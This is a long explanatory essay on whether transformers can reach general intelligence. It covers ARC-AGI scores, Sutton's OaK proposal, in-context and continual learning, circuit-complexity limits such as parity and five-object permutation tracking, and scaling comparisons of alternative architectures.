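AlexNot scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation set, equivalent to 16 of its 120 puzzles. Each puzzle took 30 seconds of processor time and cost $0.000035, while people take a median of 2.3 minutes. Case and Danger say the score is on a par with the top three entries in the 2025 contest. ARC Prize lists those at 24.0%, 16.5% and 12.6%, so AlexNot's score is close to the third but far below the first. The contest also used private puzzles, which are a stricter test.

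The result is still remarkable for a system without learned weights, and AlexNot's programs are fully readable. Combined with the neural system that won in 2025, AlexNot reached 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. The winner had scored 24% by itself, probably on a partly different set of puzzles, so the exact gain is uncertain. Case and Danger see AlexNot as evidence that symbols can add something to neural networks, but they don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

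But AlexNot's pattern-matchers contain the kind of human knowledge that Sutton warns against in "The Bitter Lesson", and they suit ARC particularly well because its designers built the puzzles from the same basic concepts. A variant of AlexNot has worked beyond grid puzzles, rediscovering differential equations from sparse, noisy measurements, but someone would still have to decide what the basic operations are in medicine or law. Explicit programs also haven't kept scores from falling on harder puzzles. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) surveyed 82 approaches to ARC and found that symbolic, neural and mixed systems all scored two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1.

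*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, December 2026) is a stronger reply. It describes a system in which several copies of an open language model with 176 billion weights write programs to solve each puzzle, run them on the demonstrations, and revise the answers. The system scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, more than six times AlexNot's score, though on different puzzles. It uses much more computation but has no hand-written library of visual concepts.

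Marcus could reasonably count this as support for his view, because the system relies on explicit programs and tests them exactly. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he makes a similar claim about OpenAI's model, which recorded the state of an ARC-AGI-3 game in compact symbolic notes. He calls this "*extraordinarily* vindicating", but warns that nobody outside OpenAI knows how robust the ability is or how the system works.

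Frieder's system suggests that symbols, even if necessary, don't have to be part of the network. A language model can write them as text and have ordinary software execute them. That changes the surrounding software and perhaps the training, but not the architecture. Marcus's case for a new architecture would be stronger if models that could write and run code still made mistakes that a built-in symbolic component prevented.

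### Learning from one's own experience

Sutton wants AI to learn from acting instead of from human text. He proposes a design called OaK, for "options and knowledge", in which an agent starts with little knowledge and builds up its own abstractions.

Suppose a robot notices that open doors tend to be useful. It sets itself the task of opening doors and practises until it has a reliable way to do it, which Sutton calls an option. It then learns what usually follows, for example that opening the door takes ten seconds and gives access to the corridor. It can now plan a route with "open the door" as a single step, and build more complex options on top of it. The robot never stops learning, and it adjusts a separate learning rate for each of its weights from experience. Sutton's programme therefore includes control over learning, but it also requires the agent to find its own problems and data.

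No one has shown a complete OaK agent at a large scale, and the best evidence concerns one obstacle to building it. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained an image network on thousands of small tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart. With standard training, the network got about 89% right on an early task but only about 77% by the 2,000th, roughly the same as a linear model. This differs from catastrophic forgetting because the network had lost its ability to learn new things, whether or not it remembered the old ones. The network kept learning when they regularly reset a small number of little-used units, which is a change to the training procedure that works with standard networks.

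The strongest reply is that transformers can learn from experience too, as Cursor's Composer does. Starting with human text also helps in practice, because an agent that begins by acting at random may never write a working program, and so never get a reward to learn from. A model already trained on a lot of code will succeed some of the time from the start.

Jerry Tworek used to find this reply convincing. At OpenAI he called himself a reinforcement learning maximalist, and in 2024 he thought AGI might arrive the following year. *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构*, an August 2026 article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives his reasons for changing his mind. Models kept improving at reasoning and on tests, but the progress did not fully carry over into reliable work outside the laboratory. Tworek thinks this is because researchers design the training tasks and the tests with the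 same abilities in mind, while users bring vaguer problems in combinations that nobody trained for. On his account, the model does not learn from new kinds of failure itself, so researchers have to take it back to the laboratory to fix each one.

Tworek also distinguishes between learning from experience and reinforcement learning. Someone learning to kick a ball tries, sees where it goes and adjusts, which is much like reinforcement learning. Someone learning mathematics may read a definition, compare it with others and think about it until it makes sense, without a reward or thousands of attempts. He suspects that the brain uses several learning methods, in which case more reinforcement learning alone would not be enough.

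He proposes building the ability to learn into the architecture through meta-learning, so that a model can adapt quickly to its users without forgetting. His view is close to that of the researchers who want networks to direct their own learning, though he reached it by working with the largest models. His testimony carries some weight because he helped to push the rival approach as far as it had gone. But he offers no measurements of the gap between tests and real work, and he now has a company, Core Automation, whose success depends on the gap being real.

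His co-founder Rohan Anil, who helped lead the pre-training of Google's Gemini, shares Wang and colleagues' objection to fixed depth. He regards long written reasoning as a patch for a network that can't compute for long enough internally. Neither founder thinks the transformer has to be abandoned completely. Anil also insists that a better design is useless in practice unless it runs efficiently on existing hardware.

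## Can a model with fixed weights learn a new job from its context?

Tworek complains that researchers have to take a model back to the laboratory for each new kind of failure. That would matter less if the model could learn from its failures in context. Supporters of scaling think it can. They see training as the outer loop and argue that in-context learning is already the inner loop that critics want to build. *When Context Sticks* (2026) traces the modern form of this idea to OpenAI's work on GPT-3.

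### Gradient descent without changing a weight

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, can do the same calculation as a step of training.

Suppose the context contains $N$ examples, each with an input $x_i$ and an answer $y_i$. An ordinary learner that predicts $Wx$ would start from some weights $W_0$ and try to reduce its average squared error on the examples. If the loss is half of that average, which keeps the formulas tidy, one gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by

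$$\Delta W=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-W_0x_i)\,x_i^{T}$$

For a new input $x$, the learner now predicts

$$(W_0+\Delta W)\,x=W_0x+\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-W_0x_i)\,(x_i\cdot x)$$

The last sum is linear attention. The query is the new input, the keys are the example inputs, and the values are the errors $y_i-W_0x_i$. Fixed matrices can compute all of these from the tokens, and another can multiply the result by $\eta/N$. The layer therefore gives the prediction the learner would make after one training step, although the layer's own weights have not changed.

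Suppose the examples are (1, 3) and (2, 6), $W_0$ is zero and $\eta/N$ is 0.2. A gradient step moves the weight to 0.2 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = 3, so the learner predicts 12 for an input of 4. Attention multiplies the query 4 by the keys 1 and 2, which gives 4 and 8, and then computes 0.2 × (3 × 4 + 6 × 8) = 12. If the context contains (1, −1) and (2, −2) instead, the same matrices predict −4, so the layer has followed two different rules without retraining.

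But the step size works only for examples with numbers roughly this large. Given (3, 9) and (5, 15), which follow the rule "multiply by three", the layer would predict 81.6 instead of 12. The single-weight learner at the beginning of the report had the same weakness, because its outer loop had found a step size for one family of tasks.

Von Oswald and colleagues also trained linear-attention layers on a stream of new regression tasks. The weights of a single trained layer matched the construction, and networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent. But a single softmax layer could not match gradient descent, and the researchers expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning in real transformers.

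### What happens in full-size language models

A proof that some weights can carry out gradient descent doesn't show that pre-training finds them. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) pointed out in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that in a model the size of Meta's LLaMA-7B, the construction would need key and query matrices that are more than 99.99% zeros. The real matrices have far fewer zeros. The factor $\eta/N$ would also have to change with the number of examples.

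They then gave LLaMA-7B eight examples of news classification in ten orders. Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order, but the model's predictions varied with the order, which counts against the simplest version of the theory. The model could still be learning, since people's learning also depends on the order they see things in.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled attention heads (a layer's parallel attention operations) in 12 language models to find which ones in-context learning depends on. Some heads find and copy relevant tokens from earlier in the text. Others compute a compact code for the task, which might mean something like "give the opposite". Learning from a few examples depended mainly on the heads that encode the task, especially in larger models. That sounds more like recognizing a task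 than learning one, but a code might also describe a combination of tasks that never came up in training.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved a result that sounds much stronger. The effect of a context on a transformer block is exactly the same as a change to the weights of its feed-forward layer. Let $a$ be the attention output without the context, and let $\delta$ be what the context adds to it. Ignoring the connections that skip layers, the equivalent change to the feed-forward layer's first matrix is

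$$\Delta W=\frac{(W\delta)\,a^{T}}{\|a\|^{2}}$$

With single numbers, let $W=2$, $a=1$ and $\delta=2$. The network computes 2 × 3 = 6. Without the context, it would need a weight of 6 to get the same result, so $\Delta W$ is 4.

The result shows that a context can have the same effect as a small weight change, but not that the change will be useful. The formula holds even for a network with random, untrained weights and for a meaningless prompt. The required change also differs from one token to the next, so no single set of updated weights has "learned" the context. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that writing the changes as gradient descent is partly a matter of algebra.

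In most jobs, people learn more from feedback on their own attempts than from worked examples. Language models can also learn from such feedback to some extent. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, put scored attempts into the context and found that models shifted their answers towards the high-scoring ones. They also proved that attention can imitate a standard reinforcement learning method, although the match is exact only under simplified conditions.

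How far in-context learning generalizes seems to depend on how varied the training was. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers on linear functions. Networks trained on a narrow range of functions could learn only similar ones in context, but those trained on a wide enough range switched to a solution that worked for every linear function. This fits Gwern's argument that varied tasks turn a network into a general learner. But linear functions are a well-defined family, and it's much harder to say whether pre-training on text is varied enough for a model to learn nursing or bookkeeping in context.

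### Thirteen attempts in nine minutes

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) gives the clearest demonstration of in-context learning by trial and error. It describes DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, a transformer that moves around a simulated 3D world, which it sees in first person. Each task has its own rules. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might replace them with other objects. When the game hides these rules, the agent has to experiment.

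DeepMind trained the agent by reinforcement learning on tasks from a pool of 25 billion, favouring those at the edge of its abilities. In each training episode, the agent had between one and six trials at a task. The world reset before each trial, but the agent kept its memory of earlier ones, so it could do better by exploring first and using what it found in later trials.

DeepMind then fixed the weights and tested the agent on 1,000 new tasks, with up to 13 trials each. Its score rose with more trials on over 80% of the tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players, although the players had complained of lag. Larger networks and longer memories helped most when the agent had many trials, which suggests that scaling improved its ability to adapt and not just its first attempts. A plain recurrent network could not adapt in this world, but with attention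 added it achieved most of the transformer's performance.

This is good evidence that training can produce an inner loop inside a transformer. But each trial lasted at most 40 seconds, so 13 trials took less than nine minutes, and the agent's memory was cleared before the next task. The agent also failed a task that people could solve, which required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations were extremely rare in training. A model that could learn only tasks similar to those in its training would have trouble with many new jobs.

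More general models now do similar things, as GPT-6 Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games. In *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of work leading up to the Adaptive Agent, Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) call transformer agents "meta-learners by design". They also warn that, without precise measures, it is hard to tell whether a large model's abilities are genuine meta-learning, or learning to learn.

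### Notes for a longer job

If a job produces 30,000 tokens of useful material a day, a context of two million tokens would fill up in about 67 working days, or roughly three months. After that, a person or program would have to select which material the model reads.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes how current agents manage their context. A coding agent reads a file of instructions about the project at the start of each session. When needed, it can also open folders of "skills", which contain instructions for particular kinds of work. Retrieval software searches a larger store and adds relevant passages to the context. When the context fills up, the agent summarizes hours of work in a few thousand tokens, recording decisions, changes and unfinished tasks. Developers have also begun to train models to manage their own context. In a method called Context-Folding, the model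 works on a subtask separately and keeps only a short summary, which cuts the active context to about a tenth of the size.

These methods let an agent work on tasks far too long to fit in its context. In tests by the evaluation group METR, Claude Opus 4.5 could use up to eight million tokens on a task, 40 times what fits in its context. It could complete longer tasks than any other model at the time. However, finishing a long task doesn't show that an agent will do the next one better.

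*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a February 2026 essay, argues that agents could mostly learn a new job without changing their weights, by using long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation. It only sketches a way to train models to do this.

The main weakness of notes is that they lose information. If every round of summarizing kept 90% of what mattered, only 12% would remain after 20 rounds. An agent can avoid this by keeping the full record, but then it has to know what to search for. An experienced worker, by contrast, often notices that something is wrong before knowing which past case it resembles.

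There is also some evidence that notes don't accumulate well over a series of tasks. In the comparison of eight learning methods on Qwen3-8B, those that rewrite the prompt and leave the weights unchanged adapted quickly to each new stage but got worse on later tasks. A stronger model might write better notes.

### The overhang argument

The essay on the overhang says that leading models have two kinds of memory, each better than any person's. Their weights hold enough knowledge to score over 90% on a set of graduate-level science questions where experts score about 70%, and their context can hold whole books word for word. But nothing moves from the context to the weights, and the "overhang" is the ability that goes unused as a result. If someone connects the two and no other major obstacle appears, AI could improve suddenly, and AGI could arrive sooner than most people expect.

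Supporters of scaling can use this argument too, by saying that existing memory is underused and that better notes will close much of the gap. The essay leans towards changing the weights, because in-context learning probably only recombines and adapts what the model can already represent, while new weights might form new abstractions. That is plausible and consistent with the Adaptive Agent's trouble with tools, but the essay offers no experiment that distinguishes adapting existing representations from forming new abstractions.

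In a reply below the essay, a reader argues instead that models lack the right training data. Books and PDFs rarely show someone failing at a job, getting feedback and gradually improving. A network such as Titans might therefore have an architecture that can learn over long periods, but lack the training data that would teach it to do so. The same could be true of an ordinary transformer with a long enough context.

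Developers could train a model on records of people learning jobs over several months, or use reinforcement learning on tasks that reward long-term improvement, without changing the architecture. The reader's third suggestion, building the tendency to learn into the network, would change it, and would be most useful if such records remained scarce. A good first experiment would be to train an ordinary transformer on these records and see whether it begins to improve over many sessions.

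### Patel and the saxophone

The best-known case against relying on context comes from the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. In a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel described spending over a hundred hours building small tools that use language models for the show's post-production. He concluded that companies struggle to get humanlike work out of these models because the models lack basic abilities, not because managers are too cautious. He considers the ability to improve on the job the most important one they lack.

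Patel compares teaching a fixed-weight model through its context to teaching the saxophone to a series of children, in a comparison summarized by TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2025). Each child tries the piece once, with only written notes on what the previous child did wrong. No child learns to play, however good the notes become. Ilya Sutskever later agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle, according to the publication *Transformer*.

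The comparison works well for skills that are hard to put into words, but it is unfair to language models in two ways. A model starts out more like a professional musician who has never played this piece than like a beginner. It can also read a full record of earlier attempts, rather than just someone's notes about them, as long as the record fits in the context. The comparison is fairer once the model has to rely on summaries. Patel's direct evidence is also limited to one person's experience with the models of early 2025.

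Later that year, Patel (2025) argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that a humanlike learner wouldn't need special training for each skill, an objection later put to Amodei. Outsiders can check this more easily, because spending on such training should fall as in-context learning improves. Patel could still be wrong if spending keeps rising, because training a skill once for millions of users may be cheaper than having every copy learn it.

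### Two languages in a row

The Google researchers who built Hope tested whether a model can learn one skill from its context and then add another. They used Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with little training data. The models first learned each language separately and translated it into English. They then learned both languages, one after the other, before translating.

With context alone, the model could handle either language by itself. When it learned both in turn, its translations became much worse, and it relied almost entirely on its pre-training. Models whose feed-forward layers kept changing during use did better with each extra level of memory. With three extra levels, the model did nearly as well as ordinary in-context learning had done on each language separately.

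Translation is better evidence than a test of facts because it requires the model to apply what it has learned to new sentences. The test also directly checks whether the model can keep one skill while learning another, though it covers only two skills. An employee who learned one language and then another would not usually forget the first.

The reason for the drop is less clear. Attention doesn't erase the material on the first language while it stays in the context, so the model may have had trouble finding or separating the relevant parts. Newer models may be better at this. Software could also store separate notes on each language and load only those needed for a given sentence. Because the comparison was with plain in-context learning, the test is evidence against putting everything into one context, but much weaker evidence against using well-organized notes.

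### Telling skill from a good set of notes

None of these experiments measures improvement over months of work. SlopCodeBench, a 2026 benchmark by Orlanski and colleagues listed in Gwern's *‘continual learning’ directory*, comes closer in length, but it measures how coding agents degrade over long tasks with many rounds of changes. An agent that didn't degrade could still fail to improve from one task to the next.

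A more direct test would give a model the same job for many sessions. For example, it could handle insurance claims for 120 working days, with some new kinds of claim each day that its notes don't cover. Notes can store facts, such as that the Lyon office requires a certain form, but getting better at spotting a kind of fraud that nobody has written down is a skill.

The researchers would run three versions of the model. One would have no memory between sessions, another would keep notes and a searchable record, and the third would do the same but also train its weights on that record each night. After 120 days, all three would switch to another job for a month and then return to insurance, to show how much of the insurance job they had retained.

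Defenders of fixed weights would need to show that the version with notes keeps improving on new kinds of claim even after the record has outgrown its context, without engineers rewriting the notes or retraining the model. If it also kept up with the version that trained every night, there would be little reason to change the weights, except perhaps to save money.

To support the critics, the version with notes would have to level off while the version with changing weights kept improving. That result would show that lasting learning should change the weights, but not that transformers must be replaced, because training them each night with ordinary gradient descent might be enough. Showing that a network should direct its own learning would require a fourth version, built to do so and given the same experience, that learned more or forgot less than the transformer trained each night.

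## Are there computations a transformer cannot perform?

An experiment like the insurance test would show only what a few particular models can learn. A theorem can cover every transformer of a given depth, whatever its weights and training data. Bui's argument that scale cannot produce AGI lacked a proof of this kind. Such proofs exist, but the limit they establish is narrower than the one Bui's argument would need.

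### A fixed number of steps

A transformer with 60 layers applies them in sequence to produce each token, whether the input is a short question or a whole book. A longer input requires more computation, but the extra computation runs in parallel.

Complexity theorists study this kind of limit with circuits, networks of simple gates that work on zeros and ones. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) defines a circuit's depth as the longest path from any input to the output. The class TC0 contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input gets longer. The number of gates may grow, but no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Each gate in these circuits outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1.

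*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that such circuits can do everything a transformer does in a single pass. The proof assumes logarithmic precision, meaning that the number of bits in each of the transformer's internal numbers grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. This allows some multiple of 10 bits for a thousand tokens and the same multiple of 20 bits for a million, which is enough to count the tokens.

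The limit doesn't depend much on the assumed numerical precision. Real models use a fixed number of bits for each number, and *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) places fixed-precision encoders, which read text but don't generate it, in a smaller class than TC0. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) shows that transformers stay inside TC0 even with far more precision than any practical computer would use.

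TC0 is still a broad class of computations. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* also shows that a transformer can evaluate a constant-depth circuit if its input includes a suitable description of that circuit. A transformer with fixed weights can therefore carry out different procedures depending on its input, even in a single pass.

### Parity is possible but hard to learn

Parity is the question of whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. It looks like a task that requires going through the string in order, but a shallow circuit can answer it. For four digits, let $T_k$ be a gate that outputs 1 if there are at least $k$ ones, and compute

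$$T_1-T_2+T_3-T_4$$

The string 1011 has three ones, which gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the number of ones is odd. For 1010 the result is 1 − 1 + 0 − 0 = 0, so the number of ones is even. One more gate can check whether the result is at least 1. A longer string needs more gates, but never more than two layers. Parity is therefore in TC0, and the theorem doesn't rule out a transformer computing it.

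Trained transformers nevertheless do badly on parity, especially at lengths not seen in training. One possible reason is that if no training string has more than 40 ones, nothing in training requires the circuit's gate $T_{41}$. A recurrent network can instead keep a single digit in memory and flip it whenever it reads a one, which works at any length.

*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) gives evidence of this from state tracking, in which a model must follow something that changes step by step. The transformers seemed to learn largely separate solutions for each length. *A Held-Out Transition-Pair Falsifier for Long-Horizon Non-Abelian State Tracking* (2026) summarizes similar findings. Transformers needed much more data than recurrent networks as the sequences grew longer, and what they learned at one length helped little at others, or even hurt performance.

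### Hope on six formal languages

In the Nested Learning paper, Behrouz and colleagues tested several networks on formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule. Besides parity, they used strings with an even number of a's and strings that repeat "ab" an even number of times. Three other languages require counting, for example strings in which a run of a's is followed by an equally long run of b's. Each language had two sets of test strings.

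| Network | Parity, two test sets (%) | The two other even-number languages (%) | Three counting languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 46.4 and 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Linear attention | 78.1 and 0 | 0 | 100 |
| DeltaNet | 98.2 and 10.1 | 0 | 100 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network from 1997) | 100 and 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Self-referential matrix | 100 and 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Hope | 100 and 100 | 100 | 100 |

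The delta rule helps explain why DeltaNet did poorly on parity. A network can track parity in a single number by starting at 1 and multiplying by −1 each time it reads a 1. DeltaNet multiplies the old content by one minus a step size. Because the step size is between 0 and 1, this can shrink the number but never reverse its sign. The self-referential matrix doesn't have this restriction because it can use its own contents to compute the new value.

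Behrouz and colleagues present the test as an example of a limitation on "non-parallelizable tasks", but constant-depth circuits can recognize all six languages. The transformer's failures therefore reflect what it learned rather than a limit on what it could express. Its successes don't follow from the theorems either. It scored 100% on the language of equal runs at the lengths tested, although *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* proves that no fixed-precision encoder can recognize that language at every length.

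Hope's result is still useful because, unlike the LSTM and the self-referential matrix, Hope can train largely in parallel. But the test included no task that researchers believe is outside TC0.

### Five people swapping rooms

Lee (2026) used such a task in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*. Five people each have a room, and a document lists who swapped rooms with whom. The model has to give each person's final room.

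The order of the swaps matters, so counting them, as one can for parity, is not enough. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cem are in rooms 1, 2 and 3. If Ana swaps with Ben and then Ben swaps with Cem, Ana ends up in room 2. If the same two swaps happen in the opposite order, Ana ends up in room 3.

Mathematicians call this composing permutations of five objects, or the $S_5$ word problem. With four or fewer objects, the problem splits into stages that shallow circuits can handle, but this fails with five. In 1989, David Barrington proved that the five-object problem is as hard as any in NC1, a class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. So if constant-depth threshold circuits could solve it, they could solve everything in NC1.

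Most complexity theorists think TC0 and NC1 are different, but Lee still described this as a conjecture on 18 November 2026. It may be settled soon. A week later, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) described a series of AI proofs about the minimum work that a computation requires. One settled how fast computers can multiply large matrices, including a lower bound that Aaronson had never expected to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. Aaronson does not list a proof that TC0 and NC1 are different.

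Many practical tasks are at least this hard. *M²RNN* (2026) gives tracking chess moves and evaluating programs as examples, and *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) proves that following shuffled objects through a video can be the same problem.

But a transformer would need little extra depth. It could first combine neighbouring pairs of swaps, then pairs of the results, and so on. A list of 1,000 swaps shrinks to 500 permutations, then 250, and reaches a single one after ten rounds. A million swaps would take twenty rounds. According to *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026), the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the list's length, unless TC0 and NC1 are equal. Large models have dozens of layers, so the theorem alone doesn't rule out that they could track swaps through texts of practical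 length, if they learn this method in training.

In practice, transformers fail well before they reach the complexity limit. Without written reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, correctly composed two permutations in only 3 of 100 attempts. It usually gave the latest permutation as its answer. A shallow circuit can compose two permutations, so the complexity limit cannot be the cause. Lee likewise warns that a theorem about inputs of unlimited length doesn't explain errors on short ones.

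### Writing the steps down

The usual reply to these theorems is that transformers don't have to answer in a single pass. Given the string 1011, a model can write "odd, odd, even, odd", one word per digit. Each word depends only on the next digit and the previous word, so a fixed number of layers is enough, and the last word is the answer. The text serves as the memory that a recurrent network would keep in its hidden state.

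With written steps, the amount of sequential computation grows with the input, so the proof that places transformers in TC0 no longer applies. Lee cites a result that, under standard conjectures, a number of steps proportional to the input's length lets a transformer recognize every regular language. These are the languages that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize in one reading, and they include parity and the five-object problem. (Recurrent reasoning models such as HRM and TRM get their extra steps by repeating layers instead of writing.)

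Computing the parity of a 1,000-digit string step by step takes 1,000 extra tokens. The model can read the digits in parallel, but it has to write the extra tokens one at a time, and each takes a full pass through the network. The text also doubles in length, which quadruples the comparisons in attention. Mistakes carry forward too, so if each step is right 99.9% of the time, all 1,000 steps are right only about 37% of the time.

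Lee's experiments show the benefit and drawbacks of writing out reasoning. When Qwen3.8-27B did so, it composed two permutations correctly in 96 of 100 attempts. It made no mistakes with 8, 16 or 32 permutations, but used about 230 to 250 tokens per permutation. With 256, it got every step right in only one of four attempts, although it never ran out of space.

Three stronger models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, solved all five documents with 1,000 room swaps by reasoning alone, while four of the ten models tested solved none. Sonnet typically wrote about 28 tokens per swap and Sol about 16.

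Lee's alternative was to have the model only read the swaps, in chunks of 50 lines, while an ordinary program applied them in order.

| Method, for 1,000 swaps | Documents solved | Median time (seconds) | Mean cost per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5, written reasoning | 5 of 5 | 136.1 | $0.333 |
| Sonnet 5.5 with a program | 5 of 5 | 10.4 | $0.148 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, written reasoning | 5 of 5 | 313.5 | $0.203 |
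| GPT-6.1 Sol with a program | 5 of 5 | 28.0 | $0.114 |

Much of the time saved comes from reading the chunks simultaneously. The program did the part that is hard for a fixed-depth network, so a change to the surrounding software was enough. But keeping an exact record doesn't help much if the model misreads the events, and these documents were very easy to read. A simple pattern-matching script with no language model also solved every one. On 500 ordinary comments from software projects, a small model that Lee had adapted to the task read 68.8% of the values correctly, compared with 61.0% for guessing from how often each value occurred.

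### A rule with one case missing

Another claimed limit of transformers is that they can only interpolate, meaning they predict new cases from their similarity to cases in the training data. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) tested this with a task on which interpolation gives the wrong answer.

The task is to predict a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Three cells have eight possible patterns, and Gray hid one of them by not scoring the model's predictions where it occurred.

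Suppose the hidden pattern is 101, which should produce 0. The three most similar patterns, 001, 111 and 100, all produce 1, so a method that copies its nearest neighbours gets the hidden case wrong. Gray proves that several more sophisticated similarity methods also fail, and they all scored zero.

Predicting four steps in a row gave the model another source of information. If it wrongly predicts 1 after the pattern 101, its predictions for nearby cells are usually wrong at the next step, and training does score most of those. Gray fed the model's predicted probabilities into the following step without rounding them, so the gradient could propagate back to the original mistake.

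A two-layer transformer recovered the missing case with up to 100% accuracy, and an analysis of the best models confirmed that they computed the exact rule. But after 50 passes through the training data, only 8 of 80 runs had succeeded. With 220 passes, 47 of 60 runs succeeded on patterns that had failed at first.

Accuracy depended heavily on the training method. On a related rule with 8 of 32 patterns hidden, the model got 96.7% of the hidden cases right when trained with unrounded predictions and 65.5% with rounded ones. When trained to predict only one step, it scored 63.1%, about the same as always giving the most common answer. A convolutional network, which looks only at nearby cells, reached 100%, so this ability isn't unique to transformers.

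Gray also tried ordinary next-token training on chains of two whole-number operations, leaving out one pair of operations. On the four pairs Gray examined closely, the transformer scored between 28% and 73%, compared with at most 18.2% for interpolation. But it had seen each operation in other pairs, so it had to combine familiar operations in a new way rather than discover an unknown one.

Gray presents the work as proof of what is possible on small artificial tasks, not as evidence that any particular language model does the same. Interpolation is guaranteed to fail only for the first rule. Gray also writes that even without a fundamental limit, there could still be practical limits. With these caveats, the result refutes the claim that the architecture can only interpolate.

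It doesn't conflict with the complexity theorems, because the rule always involves just three cells. Gray accepts that transformers often fail on inputs longer than those they trained on, but attributes this to a limitation specific to length rather than computation. That seems right for parity, but for permutations of five objects, the limit at unlimited lengths is probably computational.

### What the limit means for general intelligence

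These theorems would be a serious obstacle if general intelligence required a network to follow arbitrarily long chains of events in one pass, but people don't do this. Someone tracking 1,000 room swaps would go through them one at a time, probably with pencil and paper. Neither Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI nor ARC Prize's forbids a model from doing the same.

The limit matters more when the model has no time to write out intermediate steps. A robot watching someone shuffle cups can't spend several minutes describing each move. A network that updates an internal state could be much better suited to tasks like this, even if a transformer could eventually give the same answer.

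But replacing the transformer doesn't necessarily remove the limit. Lee notes that it also applies to Mamba, a recurrent design that can train in parallel. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* suggests that high parallelism in general probably restricts what a model can compute. The parallelism that lets companies train transformers on enormous amounts of text may therefore also limit their sequential computation. Written reasoning moves the sequential work from training to use, where a model does it only on problems that need it.

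The theorems also have no bearing on the debate about lasting learning, because they concern what a network can compute from an input and not what it keeps afterwards. Passing these tests does not bring a network much closer to general intelligence either. The LSTM solved all six formal languages, but transformers still replaced LSTMs in language models.

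## Do the alternatives keep their advantage in large models?

LSTMs lost to transformers because transformers made better use of more data and compute, and the same could happen to the newer alternatives. Hope's largest version has 1.3 billion weights, while Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion. A lead at the smaller size could grow or disappear long before a model reaches the larger one.

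### A constant lead or a growing one

In a fair comparison, researchers train two architectures with the same data and compute and tune both with equal care. They repeat the comparison at several model sizes and fit a scaling law to each architecture. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025), for example, covers four sizes from 100 million to 3 billion weights and five compute budgets. At each budget, a fitted curve shows which size works best for each design, so the comparison is fair to a design that works best with more weights and less text.

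Suppose a transformer's loss follows

$$L=A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is compute and $\alpha$ is 0.05. A new design that lowers $A$ by 5% has a 5% lower loss at every budget. To match it, the transformer always needs about 2.8 times the compute.

Suppose the new design instead raises $\alpha$ to 0.06, and the two designs start with equal loss. After a millionfold increase in compute, the new design's loss is 13% lower, and the transformer needs 16 times the compute to match it. After another millionfold increase, the new design's loss is 24% lower, and the transformer needs about 250 times the compute. Only a higher exponent would support the claim that a new architecture opens up a new regime, because a lower $A$ just means the same progress takes less compute.

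Exponents are hard to measure, though. The five budgets in *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* differ by a factor of 20 at most, and over that range, raising the exponent from 0.05 to 0.06 lowers the loss by only 3%. Careless tuning could easily hide a difference that small or create a false one.

In a 2020 study of scaling laws, OpenAI researchers found that LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a text about as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later ones. In 2022, Google researchers compared ten architectures and found that the best design at one size wasn't always the best at another.

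### Olmo Hybrid

The most informative recent comparison comes from the Allen Institute for AI. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, tested a hybrid model with three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. Gated DeltaNet is a DeltaNet whose memory also decays:

$$S_t=g_t\,S_{t-1}\big(I-2\beta_t k_tk_t^{T}\big)+v_tk_t^{T}$$

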